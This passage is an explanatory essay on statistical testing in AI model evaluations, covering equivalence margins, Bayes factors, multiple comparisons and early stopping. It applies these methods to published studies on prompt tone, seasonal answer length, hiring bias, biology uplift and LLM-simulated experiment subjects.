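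Some researchers avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one at which the equivalence test would have succeeded, which shows how tightly the data bound the effect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, does this because almost any effect would have differed significantly from chance with over 11,000 paired trials. For the two models in the main example, the smallest margin is 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.064, or about 0.31 points.

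This figure is informative, but it can't show that a difference is harmless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which covers changes in the models used as automatic graders, calls such figures "exclusion bounds", meaning that they rule out effects of at least that size but don't establish equivalence. One of its bounds was 0.43 standard deviations, which it treats as inconclusive because no sensible margin would be that wide. It adds that effects smaller than the bound could still build up if a process repeats many times.

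### A trial with too few people

Trials with human subjects are still short of data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with leading mid-2025 models that had no safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked individually on five tasks, such as growing human cells and assembling DNA.

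Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. People with models did somewhat better on individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059).

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models makes people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper ends of the two intervals match by coincidence.)

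If the smallest uplift that matters is 1.5 or 2 times, this result is inconclusive, because the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures, but the interval supports this only if "substantially" means more than 2.6 times. Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times for Claude Opus 4 is just above the interval, but Anthropic chose it for scores on written plans, not for success in a laboratory.

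Researchers would need about 320 people per group, four times as many as took part, to detect a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate with 80% power. This would be very expensive because each participant had 39 four-hour sessions. Using a better outcome measure may cost less. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the people with language models reached the step. They estimated the probability that the models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Measuring progress instead of completion yields more information from each person, although partial progress towards a virus is harder to translate into risk.

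### Stricter thresholds

A simpler proposal is to keep testing against zero but require a smaller p-value as the sample grows. A commenter on Gelman's *He’s a history teacher and he has a statistics question* (2018) says that many people recommend this, and suggests confidence bounds as another way to avoid exaggerating an effect.

A stricter significance threshold does little to keep trivial differences from becoming significant. With a million answers per prompt and rates near 50%, a test at the 5% threshold has 80% power to detect a difference of 0.20 percentage points. Requiring p to be below one in a million, a threshold 50,000 times stricter, only doubles the detectable difference, to 0.41 points, and four times as many answers would bring it back to 0.20. A stricter threshold is a good defence against chance findings, but a developer who wants to ignore differences below half a point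 should use half a point as the margin.

### Bayes factors and the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

Bayesian statisticians often compare hypotheses with a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The hypothesis that a difference exists predicts nothing definite until the statistician says which differences are plausible. A common choice is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation w, called the prior. The Bayes factor in favour of zero is then

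BF = √(1 + w²/SE²) × exp(−(z²/2) × w²/(w² + SE²))

In the example of the two models, BF is 0.12 when w is 1 point. The data are about 8 times as probable if the models differ as if they don't, which is much weaker evidence than most people would infer from a p-value of 0.002.

If z stays at 3.1 as the number of prompts grows, the p-value stays at 0.002 but the Bayes factor changes. With 10 million prompts per model, the difference is only 0.02 points and the Bayes factor is close to 1. With a billion, the difference is 0.002 points and the Bayes factor is 12 to 1 in favour of no difference. This conflict between the p-value and the Bayes factor is the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, which Harold Jeffreys noted in 1939 and Dennis Lindley made famous in 1957. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) explains that the p-value depends only on the test statistic, while the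 Bayes factor also depends on the sample size.

A developer who expected differences of around 1 point has found one of 0.002 points. The Bayes factor favours zero because this difference, although three standard errors from zero, is much closer to zero than to nearly all the differences the developer considered plausible.

Using a Bayes factor only postpones the problem of trivial effects. The true difference between two models doesn't shrink as the developer collects more answers, so z grows past 3.1. If the true difference is 0.02 points, z is about 31 with a billion prompts per model, and the Bayes factor overwhelmingly rejects zero. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) stresses that Bayes factors are consistent: with enough data, they favour whichever hypothesis is true. Since the true difference is rarely exactly zero, they too will end up rejecting zero.

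The result also depends on the prior. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) says that Maurice Bartlett pointed this out within months of Lindley's paper. For the two models, the data favour a difference by 25 to 1 if w is 0.2 points and by 8 to 1 if w is 1 point. They slightly favour zero if w is 10 points, but that prior is far too wide for a behaviour this rare.

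Bayesians can use a margin too. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that replacing the zero-difference hypothesis with an interval avoids the paradox, though *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) says that similar distortions can appear with narrow intervals around zero. The simplest Bayesian approach is to calculate the probability that the difference exceeds the margin. If the developer considers all differences equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the new model is worse by more than 0.1 points is about 94%. A cautious developer may find that more useful than a non-significant result from the minimum-effect test.

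### Reporting only the interval

Evaluators could also skip the tests and report only the estimate with its confidence interval, so that readers can apply their own margins. This would avoid drawing opposite conclusions from p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, and the interval from 0.07 to 0.33 points already contains nearly all the information in the tests above.

However, someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and a test ties that decision to the margin fixed in advance. It is best to publish both the interval and the test result.

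### Whether a sample can be too large

*Theoretical false positive psychology* (Wilson, Harris and Wixted, 2022) recommends the largest possible sample for measuring an effect, but an intermediate one for testing a theory. Larger samples detect more real effects that come from nuisance factors. When researchers wrongly take such an effect as support for their theory, the paper calls the result a theoretical false positive, as distinct from an ordinary false positive, where there is no real effect. A science with very high power would therefore consist largely of "nuisance effects masquerading as theoretically important discoveries".

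In an invented example, researchers test 1,000 theories, of which 100 are true and produce an effect of d = 0.5. The other 900 are false, but nuisance factors produce an effect of d = 0.05 in a random direction. The researchers claim support for a theory if the effect is significant in the predicted direction. The table compares a test against zero with a minimum-effect test that has a margin of d = 0.2.

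| People per group | Against zero: true and false theories supported | Share true | Against the margin: true and false theories supported | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 and 24 | 60% | 16 and 5 | 77% |
| 100 | 94 and 29 | 76% | 56 and 1 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100 and 424 | 19% | 100 and 0 | 100% |

Wilson and colleagues are right that the middle sample does best when researchers test against zero. With 10,000 people per group, four out of five theories supported by that test are false. If researchers test against a margin instead, they can use the same large sample to identify every true theory and no false one, so the errors come from the comparison with zero and not from the extra data. The ideal intermediate size is also hard to find in practice because it depends on how likely the theory is to be true, as the Psychonomic Society's *The Goldilocks zone of sample size* explains.

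Testing against a margin rules out nuisance effects only if the margin is larger than they are. If some of the false theories came with nuisance effects of 0.3, the minimum-effect test on 10,000 people per group would support those theories too whenever the effect was in the predicted direction. Researchers who want to test an explanation therefore still have to measure the background level of nuisance effects, but a developer who only has to decide whether to release a model does not.

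Wilson and colleagues argued in *Science is not a signal detection problem* (2020) that true effects vary continuously in size rather than dividing into zero and non-zero. If so, researchers have good reason to ask how large an effect is, and more data helps them answer.

### Many comparisons

Evaluations usually involve several comparisons. A developer may compare two models on 20 kinds of harm. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) ran equivalence tests on all 28 pairs of eight models, using a margin of 5 percentage points and checking the results at 3 and 7. Whether a correction for multiple comparisons is needed depends on the claim.

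If the new model must be non-inferior on all 20 kinds of harm, no correction for multiple testing is necessary. A model that is too dangerous in even one respect has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that harm, and having to pass the other 19 can only make approval less likely. However, a good model may fail by chance. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a model that is truly no worse than the old one passes all 20 only about 1% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing them all, each test needs about 99% power, which takes roughly 2.5 times as many answers. Such an increase in sample size is impractical in most clinical trials but feasible in many AI evaluations.

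The developer needs to correct for multiple comparisons if they search for any difference that exceeds the margin, or pick out whichever pairs of models turn out to be equivalent. Dividing the 5% threshold by the 28 pairs gives a threshold of about 0.002 for each. With large samples, the correction reduces power only slightly. In a minimum-effect test, it only has to guard against chance findings, because the margin already excludes trivial effects.

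### Stopping early

Because a model's answers arrive in minutes, a developer can check the result repeatedly and stop as soon as it is significant. If the true difference is zero and the developer tests at the 5% threshold five times, once after each fifth of the data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. With ten checks it is 19%, and with unlimited checks it approaches 100%.

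*Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* examines this habit among biologists. It argues that most of them care less about the false alarm rate than about the share of significant results that are real, which also depends on how large and how common real effects are. That standard is reasonable for exploratory research, but less so for a release decision, where the developer wants the model to pass and chooses when to stop sampling.

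A margin reduces the problem of repeated testing but doesn't remove it. If the true difference is well below the margin, repeated minimum-effect tests will seldom give a false alarm, because the estimate settles near the true value. But if a new model is worse by exactly the margin, a developer who keeps checking a non-inferiority test will eventually get a pass. Isager and Fitzgerald's own example has this problem, because its imaginary company tests a sales tactic and keeps collecting data until one of the conclusions is significant.

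The developer can divide the 5% among a fixed number of checks, for example five at 1% each. Alternatively, the developer can decide beforehand to continue until the standard error is 0.02 points, which takes about a million prompts per model in this example. A favourable result halfway through is then no reason to stop.

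## Judging published findings

A reader of a published result usually can't rerun the experiment, but can often tell from the paper how much the result is worth. *Crud* and its relatives aside, it helps to ask the same five questions every time:

1. What did the researchers sample independently, and how many of those did they have?
2. How large is the difference in raw units?
3. How does it compare with the effects of irrelevant changes?
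4. How large would it have to be to matter?
5. Does it hold for other prompts and other models?

Few papers answer all five questions. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial that reanalyses a recent paper with basic statistics, warns that many evaluations give researchers too much confidence in results that may not hold up. Readers can sometimes work out the missing answers from the published numbers with simple arithmetic.

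### Shorter answers in December

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. It gave very short answers, or told them to finish the work themselves. OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. Some users then suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December.

In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the developer Rob Lynch describes giving GPT-4 Turbo one coding task under two system prompts, one stating that it was May and the other that it was December. He collected 477 answers for each month. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, with p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

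The difference is 212 (presumably characters, though the post gives no unit), or 5%, the figure Semafor reported. Lynch gave no confidence interval, but we can estimate one from the p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a test statistic of about 5.2. The standard error is therefore 212/5.2, or about 41, and the 95% interval runs from about 130 to 290 characters, or 3% to 7%.

A day later, the researcher Ian Arawjo posted that he couldn't reproduce the result "at N=240", as Science Times (2023) reported. He also objected to Lynch's use of a t-test, because a Shapiro-Wilk test showed that answer lengths don't follow a bell curve (p < 0.05). He concluded that ChatGPT has no seasonal affective disorder.

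The objection to the t-test is weak. A t-test compares averages, and the average of 477 answers follows a bell curve quite closely even when single answers don't, unless a few are extremely long. The Shapiro-Wilk test also has the problem Berkson described in 1938, which is that it will always be significant with enough answers.

Arawjo's failure to reproduce the result is more serious. Based on Lynch's figures, the length of a single answer had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. Arawjo had a 96% chance of detecting a difference as large as Lynch's if he collected 240 answers per month, and about a 74% chance if he collected 240 in total. So the true difference was probably smaller than 5%, or the two setups differed in some way. But even if he collected 240 answers per month and observed no difference, his confidence interval would have extended about 110 characters either way.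 Answers could still have been 2% shorter in December, so he had no grounds to conclude that there was no effect.

More answers would not have shown whether the holiday theory was right, because Lynch's 954 answers all came from one task and one pair of dates. Neither he nor Arawjo reported results for the other ten months. If the name of the month changed the length of answers for reasons unrelated to holidays, December would still have the shortest answers one time in twelve, so even a perfect measurement of all twelve months could not give the holiday theory a p-value below 0.08. A better test would use many tasks and several ways of stating the date, and would check other predictions of the theory, such as shorter answers on Sundays.

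It is also unclear whether a 5% difference in length matters. Users had complained about unfinished work, and a program can be 5% shorter because it has fewer comments. Counting unfinished programs would have tested the complaint more directly. Lynch may well have found a real difference between two prompts on one task, but that is very little evidence that the model does less work in winter.

### Polite, rude and threatening prompts

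Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Researchers have since tested many versions of this idea.

Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, asked four models 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They opened each question in one of seven tones, from flattery to a threat to delete the model, and ran the set ten times per tone. The p-values below are for the hypothesis that a model is equally accurate in all seven tones.

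| Model | Least accurate tone | Most accurate tone | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Neutral, 87.84% | Rude, 89.04% | 1.2 points | < 0.001 |
| GPT-5-nano | Polite, 86.18% | Very rude, 86.98% | 0.8 points | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rude, 87.65% | Neutral, 90.12% | 2.5 points | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Rude, 85.26% | Neutral, 88.25% | 3.0 points | none |

The rude opening gave the highest accuracy on GPT-4o and the lowest on both Gemini models, and the neutral opening did the reverse. On GPT-4o, flattery, a polite request and a threat gave accuracies within 0.1 points of each other. On GPT-5-nano, the highest and lowest accuracies differed by 0.8 points, which is fewer than five questions out of 570.

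These p-values come from a sample of ten runs, all on the same 570 questions. They show that tone affects accuracy on those questions, but not that it does so in general. The problem is clearest with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose accuracy and answer lengths were identical in all ten runs. Nine of those runs added no information, and Kumar and Dobariya acknowledge that their test is meaningless for this model.

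We can still test the difference question by question. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that Flash Lite got wrong in the rude tone and right in the neutral one. The accuracies correspond to 486 correct answers in the rude tone and 503 in the neutral one, a difference of 17, so there must have been 8 questions that the model got right only in the rude tone. If neither tone had an advantage on questions like these, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 8 would occur about 0.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is roughly 1 to 5 percentage points.

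However, these are the best and worst of seven tones, and seven tones make 21 possible pairs. Multiplying the p-value by 21 to correct for this gives about 0.10, so the study's largest accuracy difference is only weak evidence that rudeness would hurt accuracy on new questions.

The study also uses only one wording per tone, and the wordings differ in more than tone. The rude wording tells the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately, while the standing instructions ask it to reason step by step. A model told to answer immediately may skip a check it would otherwise make. To separate rudeness from haste, researchers would need a polite request for a quick answer and an insult that doesn't mention speed.

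Tone affected answer length much more than accuracy. The shortest average was 13% below the longest for GPT-5-nano and 44% below it for Flash Lite, which averaged 1,222 tokens per answer in the neutral tone and 2,195 in the polite one. Very long answers can distort these averages, but one neutral answer of 10,358 tokens added only 18 to its average, so it would take dozens like it to produce a gap of 973. A business that pays by the token should take the difference in length seriously and can mostly ignore the one in accuracy.

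In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared the prompts "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 very hard science questions, 100 times each, which gave 19,800 answers per prompt and model. They counted the questions that each model answered correctly at least 51, at least 90, or all 100 times. They then compared the prompts across questions, which correctly treats the question as the sampling unit.

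By the 51-answer standard, GPT-4o's pass rate was 4.0 points higher when it was ordered to answer (95% interval 0 to 8.1, p = 0.065), while GPT-4o-mini's was 6.6 points higher when it was asked politely (2.0 to 11.1, p = 0.006). The four comparisons at the stricter standards showed differences of at most 3.5 points, none significant. The GPT-4o-mini result, the only significant one, barely remains significant after correction for six comparisons, and it is in the opposite direction from GPT-4o's.

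The same study allows a rough comparison between tone and formatting. When Meincke and colleagues removed a sentence about how to format the answer, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 points on GPT-4o and 12.1 on GPT-4o-mini. Replacing "I order you" with "Please" changed that share by 0 and 1.5 points. By the 51-answer standard, though, formatting changed the results by 1.5 points, less than tone did. Evaluators who want to compare an effect with a background level therefore have to measure both with the same score.

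The differences on single questions were much larger. GPT-4o's accuracy differed between the two prompts by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 198 questions and no true effects, the largest difference would typically be about 20 points, so chance can't explain these. Someone who had tested only one of these two questions could have reported a very large effect of politeness, with a z of nearly 9. Lynch's December experiment did test only a single question.

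Meincke and colleagues ran this study at temperature zero, where a slight change can flip an answer from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. But they also found large swings at a temperature of 1. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), they tested five models on the same 198 questions and on 100 engineering questions, with 25 answers to each. They added eight threats, promises and appeals, including a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy. Accuracy on single questions rose by up to 36 points and fell by up to 35.

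With eight prompt additions and five models, each test has 40 comparisons with the plain prompt. Chance alone would make about two of the 40 significant, but five were significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, so some of these effects are probably real. One example is adding "This is very important to my career!", which changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy by 4.0 points (95% interval 1.4 to 6.5, p = 0.002).

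Meincke and colleagues call such effects small and conclude that threats and tips make no meaningful difference, but they don't say how large a difference would be meaningful. A company that would pay for a better model to gain 4 points should also want a sentence in the prompt that gains them for free. Their better argument is that the effects are unpredictable. All five significant results on the science questions came from two Gemini models. A fake email threatening a shutdown lowered accuracy because the models replied to the email instead of the question. A story about a mother with cancer raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the engineering questions by about 10 points, which is large enough to matter, but nobody knows whether a reworded story would have the same effect. I would not expect threats to help in general, and a developer who hopes for an exception would need to test it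 on new questions.

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 answers from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. They used five prompt styles, from friendly to condescending, and three conversation histories (none, polite or impolite), with 100 answers for each combination of model, language, style and history. Software scored each answer from 0 to 1 by averaging eight measures, such as grammar, readability and toxicity.

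Their abstract reports that politeness improves answers by up to 11%. The closest match in their English results is Llama 3, which scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after an impolite one. DeepSeek had an equally large gap in Spanish, and these are the two largest gaps in 15 comparisons (five models in three languages). Scores were higher after the polite conversation in 10 of the 15, and the average advantage was 0.013, or about 2%. When the tone of the English prompts themselves varied, plain commands averaged higher across the models (0.628) than the two polite styles (0.595 and 0.598).

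The most consistent result is in Spanish, where all five models scored highest on blunt, challenging prompts. But the models all answered the same 100 prompts. If those prompts happened to suit the scoring software, every model would score higher, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same result from five separate experiments.

The score tables give averages without intervals or standard deviations, so a reader can't work out how much of the difference between tones is noise. It is also unclear what a difference of 0.013 would mean to a user, because part of the score rewards short words and sentences. The study gives good reason to doubt that one tone is best for every language, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to choose a tone for any particular language.

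### Names on job applications

To measure discrimination, economists send employers fictitious applications that differ in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies this method to 14 language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, chose applicants with typically White names for a callback 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with typically Black names. The difference was significant at the 1% level, using standard errors that allow for related applications. The standard error is therefore at most 0.82 points (2.12/2.58), and the 95% confidence interval is no wider than 0.5 to 3.7 points.

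All the models from 2024 or later showed either no significant racial gap or one of 0.4 to 3.0 points in the opposite direction, favouring Black names. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, at 3.01 points. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had no significant racial gap but favoured women.

Whether such a gap matters depends on how many people the system screens. With 10,000 applicants from each group, GPT-3.5's gap would mean 212 fewer callbacks for the disadvantaged group, and a gap of 0.4 points would mean 40 fewer. An employer might accept neither, because each of those applicants would lose a chance over a name. GPT-3.5's gap also goes in the same direction as the gap field experiments found among human recruiters, so using the model would have continued an existing injustice.

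A name may suggest a person's age or social class as well as race, so an auditor should also measure how much callbacks vary between names from the same group. The format of the test can also affect the results. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, cites a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran of decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. They found that ties and preferences for a particular order were comparable in size to the demographic effects under study.

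If a model tends to pick the first candidate in a pair, and the White name always comes first, that tendency will look like racial bias. Auditors can avoid this by showing each pair in both orders. Ties are harder to deal with. Suppose a model compares 1,000 pairs, calls 900 of them equal, and prefers the White name in 60 and the Black name in 40. The gap is 2 points if the auditor counts the ties and 20 points if the auditor discards them. Both figures are correct, but readers can't judge the size of the gap unless they know how the auditor treated ties.

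Other audits disagree about the direction of the effect. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a large experiment in which several models scored candidates with women's names higher and candidates with Black men's names lower when qualifications were comparable. In India, one study found that models shortlisted more people with dominant-caste names, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect. These studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so their findings could all be correct.

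*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* is convincing evidence that the racial gap is not a fixed property of language models. Across its 14 models, those that favoured Black names also tended to favour women, which suggests that something in how developers train newer models affects both gaps. But several of the models come from the same families, so they amount to fewer than 14 independent observations. An employer can't infer much from an average over models, and should audit the one it uses, with its own prompt and the kind of applications it receives.

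### Models as subjects in psychology experiments

Researchers have also rerun published psychology experiments with language models in place of people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises a project by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from dozens of experiments and 46% to 63% of the interaction effects, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The model's effects were often larger than the human ones, and some were significant where the original study's were not.

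These percentages are less impressive than they look. If reproducing an effect means finding a significant difference in the same direction, a model whose outputs were unrelated to human behavior would still succeed nearly half the time in a large enough sample, as Waller's randomly chosen hypotheses did. The figures for interaction effects are therefore close to what chance could produce at high power. For main effects, we would expect a 77% success rate if the model captured just over half of the effects and matched the direction of the rest by chance half the time. At lower power, chance would produce fewer successes, so the same percentages would be stronger evidence that the model captures human effects.

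The model's larger effects and extra significant results could come from the low variance of its answers, so they don't show that the original studies missed something in people. The model may also exaggerate a stereotype, and according to the same summary, it is sensitive to topics such as race and gender. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiments.

*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) used AI personas to retest 133 published findings about media effects. Among the 98 findings with a reported effect size, larger original effects replicated more often. Simulated samples are therefore least reliable for small effects, which are the ones researchers most need extra data to study.

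A more informative test measures how far the simulated effect is from the human one. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, applied this test to a climate psychology experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 interventions, such as messages about the scientific consensus. They gave three models each participant's profile and asked them to predict that person's beliefs, actions and support for climate policies, all on scales from 0 to 100.

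The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions, with average errors of 24 to 26 points compared with 23 to 24. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points on average, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. Some of this error may come from sampling error in the human results, but the regressions were tested against the same results.

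Researchers can't detect this error from the number of simulated people. With about 5,000 simulated people per condition and a standard deviation of, for example, 25 points, the standard error of a simulated effect would be 0.5 points. A researcher would report an interval of plus or minus 1 point, even though the estimate is typically wrong by 9 points.

Making the answers more realistic didn't reliably make the estimated effects more accurate. Li and Ji found that giving the models examples of answers from similar people improved predictions of individual answers for all three models, but made the estimated effects worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Prompting the models to reason from a psychological theory improved the estimated effects in 8 of the 9 combinations, but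 a researcher who chose prompts by their realism would have rejected that prompt.

Li and Ji found similar problems in two further experiments with 20,785 people. All three models they used are small or old, and newer ones may do better. Until someone shows that they do, I would treat a significant effect in simulated people as a reason to run the experiment on real people, and put little weight on the size of the effect.

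### When a very small p-value is good evidence

Some researchers give advice that seems to contradict all of this. In mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model, they recommend treating a result with p = 0.02 as weak and gathering more data until p is below 0.001, because data are easy to collect.

A p-value below 0.001 is much stronger evidence of a true effect than one between 0.01 and 0.05. A study with 80% power to detect a true effect produces a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 about 21% of the time, compared with 4% when the true effect is zero, a ratio of about 5 to 1. For p-values below 0.001, the figures are about 31% and 0.1%, a ratio of about 300 to 1. When most published p-values in a field fall just below 0.05, there is reason to suspect that researchers tried several analyses and reported the best.

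With a modest sample, a very small p-value also implies a large effect. If a behaviour occurs about half the time and researchers collect 100 answers per prompt, p can fall below 0.001 only if the observed difference is at least 23 percentage points. Many interpretability experiments use a few dozen prompts, because tracing a model's computations takes time, and looking for a very small p-value works well there. It is also useful when the effect has no natural unit. For example, nobody knows how large a correlation between two internal signals has to be to matter, and the correlation changes if the researcher averages over whole answers instead of single tokens. An early study may only be able to show that the correlation is reliably positive.

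With a million answers per prompt, a difference of 0.23 points gives the same p-value, so the advice no longer protects against trivial effects.

A tiny p-value can also come from counting the wrong units. Suppose a researcher measures 10,000 pairs of tokens in each of 20 answers, and the relation is positive for every pair in 11 answers and negative for every pair in the other 9. If the researcher counts answers, the split is consistent with chance (p = 0.82). If the researcher pools the pairs and treats them as independent, 110,000 are positive and 90,000 are negative, which gives a z of about 45. The researchers who recommend small p-values know this and treat an implausibly small one as a sign that something is wrong with the analysis.

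Lynch's p-value was several thousand times smaller than 0.001. That was strong evidence that his result didn't come from an unlucky sample of answers, but it wasn't evidence of what would happen with another coding task or in months other than May and December.
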